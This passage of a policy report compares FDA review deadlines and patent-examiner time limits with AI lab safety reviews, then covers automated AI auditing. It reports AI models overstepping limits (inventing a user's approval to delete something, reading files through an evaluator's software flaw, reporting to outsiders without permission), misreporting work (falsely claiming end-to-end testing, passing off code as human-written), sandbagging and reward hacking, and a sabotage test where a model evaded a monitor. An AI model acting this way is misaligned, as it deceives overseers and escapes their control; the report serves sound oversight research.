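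Reviewers may also try less hard if each expects the others to catch any problem. Serdoz and colleagues cite some findings that duplicate ethics reviews can make a study less likely to meet ethical standards, though the cause isn't settled. The number of reviews is therefore a poor measure of protection. Three evaluators with ten days each will probably learn more if one runs the standard tests and the other two look for problems in different ways than if all three run the same tests.

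Governments could therefore share the results of routine tests and use the time saved to have a second evaluator examine the most serious risks with different methods. This would save less time than relying on a single evaluator for everything, but it would preserve some protection against a shared mistake. A second opinion is most useful for risks such as biological weapons and hacking, where one missed ability could do harm in every country that relied on the result.

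Sharing would also give a few evaluators more influence. METR already does much of the published testing, even without reliance agreements. If companies could choose which evaluator everyone else had to rely on, they might pick a lenient one. Timmers and colleagues raise the same worry about researchers who choose the board they expect to be quickest and least strict. The governments relying on the result should choose the evaluator themselves, or at least be able to reject the company's choice.

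They would also need a way to tell whether the evaluator was any good, which ethics regulators still lack. GAO's invented device suggests one. A government could give an evaluator a model deliberately trained to have a dangerous behaviour, without saying what it was, and see whether the evaluator found it. Finding one planted flaw wouldn't guarantee that an evaluator would notice a natural one, but repeated failures would be a strong reason to stop relying on its results.

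## How do agencies manage review queues, and do deadlines weaken their decisions?

The FDA can't control how many drugs companies ask it to approve, but it can decide which applications to accept, how long to spend on each and which to read first. Since 1992 Congress has tied part of the agency's budget to how quickly it decides, which let researchers test whether deadlines make decisions worse. Researchers can also test this at the US Patent Office, where examiners get less time per application after each promotion.

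### Fees, clocks and incomplete applications

For decades, critics of the FDA complained more about how long it took to approve drugs than about which drugs it rejected. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 was meant to reduce that delay. Drug companies pay a fee with each application, now more than $4 million for a new drug with clinical data, and the FDA spends the money on reviewers. In return, it promises to decide within a set time. By 2008, fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency spent reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005.

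Fees let the budget grow with the workload. New reviewers still take time to find and train, so the money helps more with a steady rise in applications than with a sudden one.

The FDA has six months to review a priority drug and ten months for most others (twelve until 1997), and it aims to meet these deadlines for nine out of ten applications. Priority drugs treat a disease that has no satisfactory treatment or significantly improve on existing treatments. For most new drugs, the review period now starts 60 days after the company applies, so the real wait is eight or twelve months. Deadlines don't reduce the work, so a surge in applications leaves reviewers less time for each one.

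The FDA uses the first 60 days to check that an application is complete. If important parts are missing, it can refuse to file the application. The review then never starts, and the company gets back only three quarters of its fee. This saves reviewers from spending months on an application that would fail because it lacked a study. It also gives companies a reason to do the preparation themselves.

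If a company submits major new data during a review, the FDA can extend the deadline by three months. Without that rule, a company could submit results from a large new trial in the ninth month and leave reviewers four weeks to analyse them.

The FDA has to make a decision by the deadline, but it doesn't have to approve the drug. It can send a complete response letter, which lists the problems that prevent approval. Once the company has dealt with them, it resubmits the application, and the FDA has a new deadline of two or six months. The agency's defenders emphasize this option. Janet Woodcock, then its drug chief, told reporters in 2008 that "FDA won't approve a drug if we are not ready," according to CTV News.

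### Priority lanes

A priority lane changes the order in which an agency reviews drugs. Unless the agency also adds reviewers, speeding up one drug's review takes time away from the others.

In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, a much faster option than the six-month review. It was meant to cut reviews from 10 to 12 months to one or two. A drug could qualify by serving one of five national priorities, including affordability and manufacturing in the United States. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, describes how it worked. Companies could submit applications in parts, which staff read as they arrived, and had more contact with reviewers. A council of experts from several fields then discussed the review team's recommendation with senior officials, but the usual FDA centre made the final decision.

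By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers for faster review and approved 12 of the drugs, including the first gene therapy for genetic hearing loss. Several were approved at least eight months sooner than normal. But the agency chose the drugs, and it may have chosen some that would have been easy to approve anyway. It also isn't clear how much other work the reviewers put aside. Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the one- to two-month timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to *DIA*, a RAPS report from an industry conference.

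The programme was also suspected of favouring companies that had met President Trump's demands, for example by lowering their prices. On 12 November Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved it. *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) also described a quiet halt, but the US health department says the pilot continues. No company has received a new voucher since the commissioner who created the programme left in May, and career scientists again oversee the timelines of the nine drugs still in it.

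One of the latest approvals raises doubts about how much the vouchers achieved. Daraxonrasib, a pancreatic cancer drug, had a voucher, but Reuters reported that the council never vetted it. The FDA approved it about as fast as it usually approves breakthrough cancer drugs under existing procedures.

The FDA is trying a different approach for drugs that nobody has taken yet. Before a first human trial, a company has to submit an investigational new drug application. The company may start the trial 30 days after submitting it unless the FDA puts the trial on hold. Nguyen notes in *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing* that, on average, more than a year passes between a company's first meeting with the FDA about an application and the final submission. Even an instant decision would therefore cut the total time from that meeting to the end of the FDA's review by less than a tenth.

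The FDA (2026) published the final design of its expedited pilot on 15 September. Companies work with research institutions that know how to prepare applications, and the agency reviews each part of an application as soon as it is ready. The FDA hopes to find problems early enough to avoid holds. Companies had until 30 October to apply to join, so the pilot has no results yet.

A simpler reform may save as much time. Some companies had been submitting more manufacturing data than a first trial requires. In June the FDA (2026) clarified what data they need to submit at that stage and estimated that this could save them 6 to 12 months. The estimate is the agency's own, but the idea is sensible, because reviewers can speed up the process by asking for less unnecessary material and still examine the rest as carefully.

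### Do drugs approved just before the deadline cause more harm?

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published in 2008 by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, is the best-known study of this question. It found that FDA approvals had bunched up in the two months before the deadline since review deadlines were introduced. Of the drugs approved in those two months, 14% later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of drugs approved at other times. A severe problem meant that the drug left the market for safety reasons or received a new black-box warning, the FDA's strongest label warning.

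The drugs approved near the deadline included Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and Baycol, a cholesterol drug withdrawn in 2001 because it damaged muscles. These cases can't show whether another month of review would have revealed the danger.

The FDA said it couldn't reproduce Carpenter's numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a senior official there, also objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If that were true, drugs approved near the deadline would be typical of new drugs. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but replied that the FDA's list had missed many more, and he published his raw data.

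KFF Health News reports the corrected figures as 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others. The near-deadline rate is about three times the other rate, down from more than four times in the original paper. The 88 drugs are 28% of the total, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority". The two sides may have counted resubmitted applications differently, since each resubmission gets its own deadline.

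The corrected result depends on few cases, about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. The gap of ten percentage points has a margin of error of about eight points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it, but the true gap could be quite small.

### The 2012 follow-up

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) first tested whether the deadlines caused the bunching. The standard deadline changed from 12 months to 10 in 1997, which created a natural experiment. The table shows how likely the FDA was to approve a standard drug still under review in a given month, relative to the study's baseline.

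| Month of review | No deadline | 12-month deadline | 10-month deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 14 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The peak in approvals moved from month 12 to month 10 when the deadline did. Differences in the drugs themselves are unlikely to explain this pattern. For priority drugs, approval was eight times as likely in the sixth month, when their deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the likelihood had fallen to a twelfth of the peak. An application that has missed its deadline no longer helps the FDA meet its target, so the agency has less reason to hurry.

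The evidence on safety is weaker. Among 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved near their deadline as for the others. The odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high, but withdrawals are rare, and the data are compatible with a ratio anywhere from about 1.5 to more than 30. Near-deadline drugs also had about 70% more safety alerts. Many of the 337 drugs were also in the 2008 study, so the two studies are only partly independent.

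Drugs were not assigned to approval dates at random. Difficult drugs probably take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often, and they might also be more dangerous. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing drugs with similar characteristics, such as their priority status and the number of existing treatments for the same disease. The comparison group also included drugs whose reviews ran past the deadline, some of which must have been difficult. Both points weaken the objection but don't fully answer it.

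The paper also suggests how a deadline could do harm. The FDA settles a drug's label, including its warnings, near the end of the review. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, staff worried that deadlines made them rush the labels and left too little time to consult outside advisers. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. If this explanation is right, reviewers may have known about a risk and still failed to warn doctors properly.

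The FDA also had a reason to favour speed. Missed deadlines are easy to see, and missing too many could have cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees. A poor decision may not become apparent for years, and even then outsiders may be unable to tell whether haste caused it.

In a separate study, Nicholas Downing and colleagues found a similar pattern in 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010. Healio (2017) reports that 23.6% of these drugs were approved near the deadline and that 32% of all the drugs later had some kind of safety problem. Downing and colleagues counted safety communications as well as withdrawals and black-box warnings. Near-deadline drugs had 1.9 times as many of these events as the others, with a plausible range of about 1.2 to 3 times.

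The study also found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half as many safety events as drugs with longer reviews. This doesn't prove that fast reviews are safer, because the FDA probably finishes quickly when the evidence is clear, but it counts against the idea that speed is always harmful. The concern is with reviews that needed more time but had to finish by a deadline.

Downing and colleagues found that the first safety event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. The voucher drugs have been on the market for a year at most, so nobody can yet say whether their reviews missed anything.

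### What patients gained from faster approval

Some patients die waiting for a drug to be approved, so faster review can save lives. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access under the user-fee laws was worth 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs the FDA approved under those laws and later withdrew caused a loss of 56,000 years, as an extreme upper limit. They calculated the gain by converting the economic value of earlier sales into years of life, which is much less direct than counting patients saved. They also counted only the harm from withdrawn drugs. Even so, their estimate of the gain would have to be far too high for the laws to have done more harm than good.

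This result is compatible with Carpenter's. Congress introduced fees and deadlines at the same time, and the extra staff the fees paid for may have produced most of the benefit while the deadlines produced most of the mistakes. Carpenter's study can't show whether drugs became more dangerous overall, because it compares drugs approved under the same system. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have been worthwhile on balance, but they also quote an AIDS activist who had campaigned for faster access and later complained that it had released toxic drugs without good evidence that they worked.

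Some fast approvals also rely on less evidence. Under accelerated approval, the FDA accepts a surrogate measure, such as a shrinking tumour, and requires a study of the real benefit later. According to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, drugs from the FDA's expedited pathways are more often subject to safety actions after approval than drugs from the standard pathways. More review time wouldn't fix that, because the trials that would supply the missing evidence haven't been done yet.

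### What happens when patent examiners get less time

Patent examiners decide whether an invention is new and not obvious by searching for earlier inventions, known as prior art, and comparing them with the application. The Patent Office gives them 19 hours per application on average, with less time for simple technologies and for senior examiners. For an application in artificial intelligence, an examiner on the lowest grade studied gets 45.1 hours, while one on the highest grade gets 23.4. Each promotion in between cuts the time by roughly 10 to 15%.

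Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through promotions that reduced their time per application, and found that they searched less and granted more patents after each one. In a policy paper, *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (2017), they report that examiners' grant rates were 13 to 29% higher at the top grade, where they had about half their original time, than at the lowest grade.

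Following the same examiners through promotions removes any fixed differences between people. Such differences could distort a simple comparison of senior and junior examiners if, for example, lenient people stay in the job longer. The comparison would also be distorted if supervisors gave senior staff better applications, but they assign applications within a technology group more or less at random, so a promotion shouldn't change the quality of the applications an examiner receives.

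Promotion changes examiners' experience and supervision as well as the time they have. The researchers accounted for supervision, and experience seems to lower grant rates. While examiners stayed on the same grade, their grant rates tended to fall as they learned to write better rejections, then jumped again when a promotion cut their time. If seniority itself made examiners more lenient, their grant rates should have risen gradually.

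The extra patents also seem to have been bad. The patents that American examiners granted after a promotion were less likely to succeed at the European and Japanese patent offices, which have similar standards and spend much more on each application. This check is imperfect because foreign offices also make mistakes and don't apply exactly the same law.

*Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020), a later study of drug patents, provides further support using the exact dates of examiners' promotions. It looked at secondary patents, which cover features such as how a patient takes the drug. After an examiner's promotion, the chance that such a patent was valid fell by ten percentage points. Patents on active ingredients showed no such fall. We would expect this difference if time was the problem, because examiners can search for a chemical structure quickly, while prior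 art on a capsule or a dose is harder to find.

In 2010 the Patent Office also gave every examiner two more hours per application, with no promotion required, and patent validity rose. Together, these findings are good evidence that lack of time caused the bad decisions, and they are much stronger than the evidence on drug deadlines.

Validity fell after a promotion but returned to its earlier level within about a year, perhaps because examiners learned to use their reduced time better. People can apparently adapt to having less time if the amount then stays the same and the work doesn't become harder.

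### Is more time worth the money?

The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that the Patent Office was right not to examine every application closely. Few patents end up in court or earn licence fees, so he thought it was cheaper to let judges study the few that matter. OpenAI's practice of releasing models and strengthening the safeguards later relies on similar reasoning.

Frakes and Wasserman did the calculation with better data and estimated that doubling examiners' time would cost $660 million a year in staff and save more than $900 million in legal fees and other costs of obtaining and disputing patents, according to Jotwell. Nearly $572 million of the savings would come from litigation, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). That figure was calculated by assuming 44% fewer patents in lawsuits and multiplying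 the reduction by the average litigation cost per patent. It could be too high if the patents that examiners would reject with more time are cheaper than average to litigate.

The estimate also goes beyond what the researchers observed for junior examiners. Doubling the most senior examiners' time would give them about as many hours as the most junior have now, which is within the range of the promotion data. But nobody has observed what junior examiners would do with twice their current time, and the benefit might be smaller.

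The researchers estimated that giving examiners 50% more time to review drug patents would reduce the share of invalid secondary patents by ten percentage points. One year of these longer reviews would bring cheaper generic drugs to market a combined 18.5 years earlier across many products. They estimated that the savings on litigation alone would be nearly twice the cost of the extra time, or more.

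Lemley's argument depends on mistakes being easy to correct later. A court can cancel a bad patent, though some people will have overpaid in the meantime. Light early review makes much less sense for a model that could help someone carry out a biological attack.

### How backlogs and fees affect decisions

The Patent Office also shows how a queue can influence decisions. American applicants whose invention is rejected can file again as often as they like, and about 40% of the applications filed in 2016 were repeats. Granting a patent is the easiest way to stop the applicant from coming back. Frakes and Wasserman found that when backlogs grew, the office raised its grant rate more in technologies where applicants tended to refile.

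The patent office's fees also gave it a reason to grant patents. In 2016, examining an application cost about $4,200, but the largest companies paid only $1,600 and smaller applicants paid less. The office recovered the rest mainly through fees that applicants pay only if they get a patent. When it was short of money, it granted relatively more patents to the applicants who would bring in the most income. Senior examiners may have known about the shortfall and responded to it without being ordered to.

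Drug companies pay the FDA's application fee before the agency decides, so approving a particular drug doesn't earn it another application fee. This limits the conflict of interest, but the FDA still depends on the industry for much of its budget.

### Which findings apply to AI labs?

The most important difference between these systems is what happens if a reviewer runs out of time. If the FDA does nothing, the drug stays off the market, but a patent examiner who can't explain within the allotted hours why an application should be rejected has to grant the patent.

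AI labs' frameworks describe a process like the FDA's, in which a model isn't released until the evidence supports it. In practice, labs often seem to work more like the patent office, in that a planned launch goes ahead unless someone finds a good enough reason to stop it, which takes time. Anthropic relied on a staff survey to launch Claude Opus 4.6 when its tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached the research threshold. The testers who felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update didn't have an argument that could stop it.

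The patent studies are therefore the better guide to how a lack of time affects a lab's reviewers. They suggest that reviewers with less time will search less and approve more, even if they are experienced and nobody tells them to lower their standards. The size of the effect won't be the same in a lab, because patent examiners work alone on many fairly similar applications, while a lab's reviewers work in teams on a few models a year and their mistakes are more visible.

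The finding that examiners recover within a year may not apply to AI labs either. A lab's reviewers rarely get a stable year to adapt, because the models, tests and schedule keep changing.

The drug studies apply less directly to AI labs. The FDA knows its deadline months in advance, and the law sets it regardless of what other agencies do. A lab's launch date depends on competition, and a rival's announcement can bring it forward, so a lab's last weeks could be more rushed than the FDA's. But a lab can postpone a launch without breaking a promise to Congress, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6 Astra for more tests. A lab that postpones loses revenue and perhaps its lead.

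Delaying a model also usually harms users less than delaying a drug. A cancer patient may have no other treatment, whereas someone waiting for a new model can usually keep using the previous one. Exceptions include security teams that want a better model to find flaws before attackers do, but early access for selected users can often meet those needs without a general release.

Labs will also find it harder than drug regulators do to learn from their mistakes. Drug regulators have decades of records on withdrawals and warnings. Anthropic replaces its strongest model every two or three months, so a problem that takes years to appear would emerge after the model that caused it had been replaced. Carpenter's corrected comparison included 314 drugs. At the pace of early 2026, the seven big AI companies together would need about seven years to release that many flagship models, and the first and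 last would be very different products.

Labs that record when each review finished could still compare those dates with problems that appeared after launch, with almost no extra effort. Data from a few reviews could reveal only a very large effect of deadlines.

### Tools that a lab could copy

The completeness check is the easiest to adopt. Before a review starts, the product team would give reviewers everything on a required list, such as a nearly final snapshot of the model, a version without safeguards for use in capability tests, the tools that users will get and a description of the planned protections. If something important were missing, the review wouldn't start and the launch date would move. Checking the list should take a day or two, far less than the FDA's 60 days. Labs shouldn't apply this rule to early capability tests, which are useful because they begin before everything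 is ready.

Extending the review deadline when a model changes would help most with tests of behaviour, such as those for which Apollo Research received two successive versions of Opus 4.6. A lab could decide in advance that any further training adds, say, five working days for reviewers to repeat the tests it might affect. Extending the deadline, as the FDA does by three months, is better than restarting the review, which would punish a company for making small repairs. But reviewers should decide which changes count, because product teams would have an incentive to call every change minor. Developers can also misjudge a change, as OpenAI did when it expected its disastrous GPT-4o update to be subtle.

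A lab could also borrow the FDA's complete response letter. Reviewers often have to choose between approving a launch and appearing to block it altogether. A standard written answer that lists the remaining problems, with a fixed time for checking the fixes, would make it normal to postpone approval. The product team should have to change something before it asks again. Otherwise reviewers could end up like patent examiners, who can stop a persistent applicant from reapplying only by granting the patent.

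The drug studies suggest that the last stage of review especially needs protection. At the FDA, labels and outside advice seem to have suffered most from the rush. The equivalent steps in an AI lab are the critique of the finished report, the final settings of the misuse filters and the warnings in the system card. Because these come last, any earlier delay leaves less time for them. A lab could reserve a minimum number of days for these steps that earlier work can't use up.

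Fees would work inside a company as well. Each product team could pay into the review budget when it submits a model, so that if the company planned twice as many releases, funding for review would rise automatically. The charge should be the same whether reviewers approve the model or not. Contracts with outside evaluators also shouldn't include a bonus if the launch goes ahead or make further work depend on a favourable result. Even with more money, a lab couldn't find more virologists within a month, so it would have to base the budget on the releases it plans for the following year.

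Of these tools, labs should be most cautious about copying priority lanes. A fix for a dangerous flaw should go to the front of the queue. If the lane is open to other work, it is likely to fill up with whatever matters most commercially, and the suspicion of favouritism around the vouchers shows how hard it is to keep the criteria impartial. A lab that wants a priority lane should staff it separately. If it borrows reviewers from other models, it should postpone those models' launches.

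## Which parts of a safety review can AI do, and how much time does that save?

AI systems already do much of the routine work in a safety review. They run test conversations, read transcripts, grade answers, repair test software and check draft reports. People still write most of the test scenarios, take part in the trials that measure human performance, read the most worrying transcripts and decide whether to release the model. The review can't take less time than this human work, however fast the AI becomes.

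### How an automated audit works

In an automated behavioural audit, one model tests another for misconduct. Anthropic released Petri, a public tool for this, in October 2025 and has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

An audit starts with a seed instruction, a short plain-language description of what to test. For example, researchers may want to know whether a model that discovers wrongdoing at work would report it to outsiders without permission. They tell an investigator model to give the model under test a routine job at an invented company, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and to hide evidence of wrongdoing in the files.

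The investigator then writes the documents, simulates tools such as an email account and plays the other people involved. It reacts to what the tested model does and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. Afterwards, a model called an AI grader scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception. Researchers read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Some models tried to report a company's supposed wrongdoing even when it was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Researchers then changed one feature of the scenario at a time and found that models reported less often if their instructions gave them less freedom to act or if the company's leaders weren't involved. Without Petri, they would have had to build each version of the scenario, run the models through it, read the transcripts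 and add up the results. Anthropic says Petri lets researchers test many such ideas with only minutes of hands-on work.

Anthropic's in-house audit is much larger, and growing. It used about 770 scenarios and 2,400 investigations for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For Mythos 5.1 in September, it used about 2,100 scenarios and 4,100 investigations. In some of these, the model worked with real software on isolated computers, which could contain copies of Anthropic's own code.

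The grader scores every transcript on several dozen measures, even irrelevant ones, so a conversation about personal finance gets a score for political propaganda. This makes the average scores hard to interpret on their own, so Anthropic uses them mainly to compare a new model with older ones. The averages also combine how often a model misbehaves with how badly. A model that gives chemical weapons advice a quarter of the time can score about the same as one that always helps to sabotage a friend's birthday party, so someone has to read the transcripts to tell them apart.

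People wrote most of the scenarios by hand, and Anthropic said brainstorming the Opus 4.6 set took many person-days. For Mythos 5.1, experts also read hundreds of transcripts, while the company's targeted tests generated tens of thousands of transcripts.

According to IT Brief Australia, Petri covers many behaviours, and Anthropic has linked it with a second open-source tool, Bloom, which examines specific behaviours in more depth. A reviewer could use Petri to look for signs of deception and Bloom to investigate them further.

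Other organisations use the same methods. The UK AI Security Institute built tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an early version of Petri, which must have helped in a review that lasted less than a week. The institute's red team now develops Petri with Meridian Labs, whose *Inspect Petri* comes with more than 170 ready-made scenarios. Anthropic also adapted its auditing agents to compare models from different companies in an exercise with OpenAI. OpenAI cited its own automated tools in 2025 when it defended its shorter testing periods. Outsiders can use Petri to test a released model through its public interface, without the developer's help. Anthropic's first trial of Petri included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had one of the highest scores for misaligned behaviour.

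### Reading more than people can

Reviews now involve far more text than people can read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of a hack of Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If the transcripts averaged one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years to read them all.

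METR gave most of this work to AI and spent about $400,000 on it. It also had to ask OpenAI to raise its usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then 400 million. Even with AI doing the reading, an outside evaluator can run short of capacity if the company restricts its use of the models. METR acknowledged that the AI agents doing the analysis were often unreliable.

Anthropic also uses AI to read records of a model's training. It had an older model, Sonnet 4.5, summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from Opus 4.6's training and then rate each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour. This is quick, but if the summary of a long transcript leaves out a strange detail, the rating won't reflect it.

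AI readers are especially useful for finding rare problems. Anthropic's automated monitoring of its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 found cases in which the model got around restrictions. In one, the model needed the user's approval to delete something, so it invented a quotation of the user giving approval. Fewer than one in 10,000 of the monitored responses were such cases, so someone who read 1,000 responses at random would have had less than a 10% chance of seeing one.

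### How reliable are AI graders?

OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* summarises a 2026 study that measured how often AI models notice misbehaviour in other systems' records. The models caught about 98% of reward hacking (cheating to get a good score), though they missed some subtle cases. They caught 71 to 81% of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). All the sandbagging examples were artificial, so the rate for real ones could be quite different.

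The AI models also raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 correct ones. If a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, checking those 5,000 takes 833 hours, including 500 hours on false alarms.

False alarms make up an even bigger share of flagged transcripts when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 transcripts contain a serious problem. A grader that catches 98 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless transcripts will flag about 1,100 in total, and only about one in eleven of those will contain a real problem. This still saves a lot of work, because people read about 1% of the transcripts instead of all of them. But they can find the two bad transcripts that the grader missed only by also reading some that it passed.

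Many safety questions have no answer key, so researchers can only compare an AI grader's judgments with those of human experts. This test is limited when the experts disagree with each other, as the chemists who red-teamed Mythos 5.1 did.

Grading is also harder when a model is trying to hide something. Anthropic told Mythos 5.1 to do an ordinary software task and secretly do a harmful one, such as weakening a firewall, while another Claude model monitored it for signs of trouble. In the setting where Mythos 5.1 did best, about 22% of its attempts completed the harmful task without raising enough suspicion to be caught. About half of all attempts completed the task, so the monitor missed more than two fifths of the successful ones, even though it could read everything Mythos 5.1 wrote. Anthropic had searched for the instructions that made the model stealthiest, so this result is closer to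 a worst case than to normal use.

Anthropic has also tested its audit on models it had trained to sabotage the company. The audit identified them, but only with a human reviewer's help. The scores alone weren't always enough to distinguish a dangerous model from one that was merely erratic. This is good evidence for using AI and people together, and it suggests that a lab shouldn't approve a model based only on its scores.

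An AI tester can also be too weak for the model it tests. Anthropic had used older models to look for loopholes in the simulated computers on which it trains new ones, but they missed some that Mythos 5.1 later found. People noticed the problem when they read training transcripts, and a full audit then found that about half of the simulations rewarded cheating or left a way to cheat. Anthropic has since found that weaker models discover more loopholes if they get much more computing time and better instructions. So a thorough AI review may save a lab less time than a quick one.

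Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators caught several recent incidents that its own evaluations had missed. In one, Fable 5.1 used a flaw in an evaluator's software to read files that should have been out of reach. This happened in one of thousands of trials, but the evaluator then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rated the incident as minor, but it shows why it is useful to have testers who build different tests.

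Anthropic lists several blind spots in its audit, including very long tasks, groups of models working together and languages other than English. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

### Do models go easy on their own family?

In Anthropic's audits, one Claude model usually grades another, which would be a problem if Claude favoured other Claude models. To check for this, the company has a model grade transcripts of bad behaviour twice, telling it once that Claude wrote them and once that another company's model did. Mythos 5.1 was about 0.1 points more lenient on a ten-point scale when told that Claude wrote the transcripts. It was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias of this kind.

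A bias of 0.1 points is too small to hide serious misconduct, though it could reverse a close comparison between two models. It didn't affect the audit of Mythos 5.1 because an earlier model, Mythos 5, did the grading. But this test only measures the effect of telling the grader which model wrote a transcript. If the grader shares a blind spot with a related model, it will overlook the same behaviour whichever name is on the transcript.

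Using graders from other companies gives some protection against that. Anthropic also tested Opus 4.6 with the public version of Petri and averaged the scores from three graders, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Opus 4.6 still scored at or near the top on safety. The three graders could also miss some of the same problems, but they are less likely to favour the same company.

In its safety review of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used Mythos 5 and a version of it without safeguards to run the test conversations, then used Mythos 5 to grade them and review the draft findings. If Mythos 5 failed to detect some kind of misbehaviour, that weakness could have affected all three steps. Using another company's model for at least one of them would be an easy improvement.

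### Opus 4.6 repaired its own tests

Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Opus 4.6 that its staff had used the model extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". A model with harmful goals could have used this work to make itself look weaker or safer than it was.

Anthropic thought the risk was small because it believed its current training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, consistent goals of its own, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. But it expected the problem to grow. It wrote that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. Anthropic said it was developing ways to reduce the risk but didn't describe any.

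The second reason is partly circular, because some of the evidence that Opus 4.6 was safe came from tests that Opus 4.6 had helped to repair. The same system card reported that the model had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors, which is a skill a saboteur would need.

The circularity is only partial, because Anthropic also had evidence from employees and customers who tried the model, and from the UK AI Security Institute, which ran its own tests. Opus 4.6 would have needed both a hidden goal and the ability to tamper with the tests unnoticed, and the record contains no sign of a hidden goal. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its outside evidence was limited because the institute had only three working days and Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment.

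An honest mistake seems a more likely danger than sabotage. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 60, fails 30 and never finishes the other 10 because the test software crashes. Its score on the tasks that ran properly is 67%. If a hurried repair counts the crashes as failures, the score becomes 60%. If the danger threshold is 65%, the model would then wrongly fall below it.

Models also sometimes misreport their own work. In June, Anthropic listed examples of Mythos 5 falling short of human researchers. In one, the model said it had tested its work end to end when it hadn't, and in another, it tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review. Clear-cut false reports are rare, occurring in 0.59% of a comparable set of training tasks for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. If the Opus 4.6 rate applied to test repairs, 1,000 repairs would include about six false reports.

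AI help with test software is still worth having. According to the same June card, Mythos 5 strengthened a testing system in response to a single request. A lab can reduce the risk by having a different model make the repairs and a person approve any change to the scoring. It can also test an older model before and after the repair. If the score changes, the repair has altered the measurement, and someone needs to find out why.

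### Errors that AI finds in human work

AI can also find mistakes in the tests themselves. Suppose the answer key for a 50-question physics test has three wrong answers. A strong model that solves every question correctly will score only 94% and look less capable than it is. If the model explains its reasoning on those three questions, an expert can see that the key is wrong.

Experts still have to check each correction a model proposes, because a lab that accepted them all would be letting the model grade its own work. A physicist can verify a calculation line by line, but it's much harder to prove that a model has the better answer about a biological experiment nobody has done.

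AI can compare a report with more evidence than a human editor has time to read. Before publishing its alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a near-final draft and access to many internal discussions, and asked whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything important. Mythos 5 described the draft as accurate and "unusually candid", but noted that Anthropic had internally grouped the file-reading incident with two other observations that the draft covered only in general terms. According to its review, the list of blind spots also left out some known gaps.

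Anthropic published the review and replied that it couldn't describe the two observations without a third party's approval and considered both less worrying than the incident it had reported. Without this exchange, readers of the card would not have known that the observations existed. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review by Claude. These reviews are useful for catching omissions, but they can't replace outside criticism because the company chooses the reviewer, writes its instructions and decides what to publish.

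### How many days could a lab save?

Labs don't publish how long each part of a review takes, so the total saving has to come from an invented example. Take the team from the queueing calculations, which needs 28 days per model. Suppose AI can speed up two thirds of that work and the remaining third depends on people. If the work happens in sequence, the new length is:

new length = old length × ((1 − p) + p / s)

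Here p is the share of the work that becomes faster and s is how many times faster it becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It gives these results for the invented team:

| Speed of the AI share | Days for the AI share | Days for the human share | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 18.7 | 9.3 | 28 |
| Twice as fast | 9.3 | 9.3 | 18.7 |
| 5 times as fast | 3.7 | 9.3 | 13.1 |
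| 10 times as fast | 1.9 | 9.3 | 11.2 |
| Instant | 0 | 9.3 | 9.3 |

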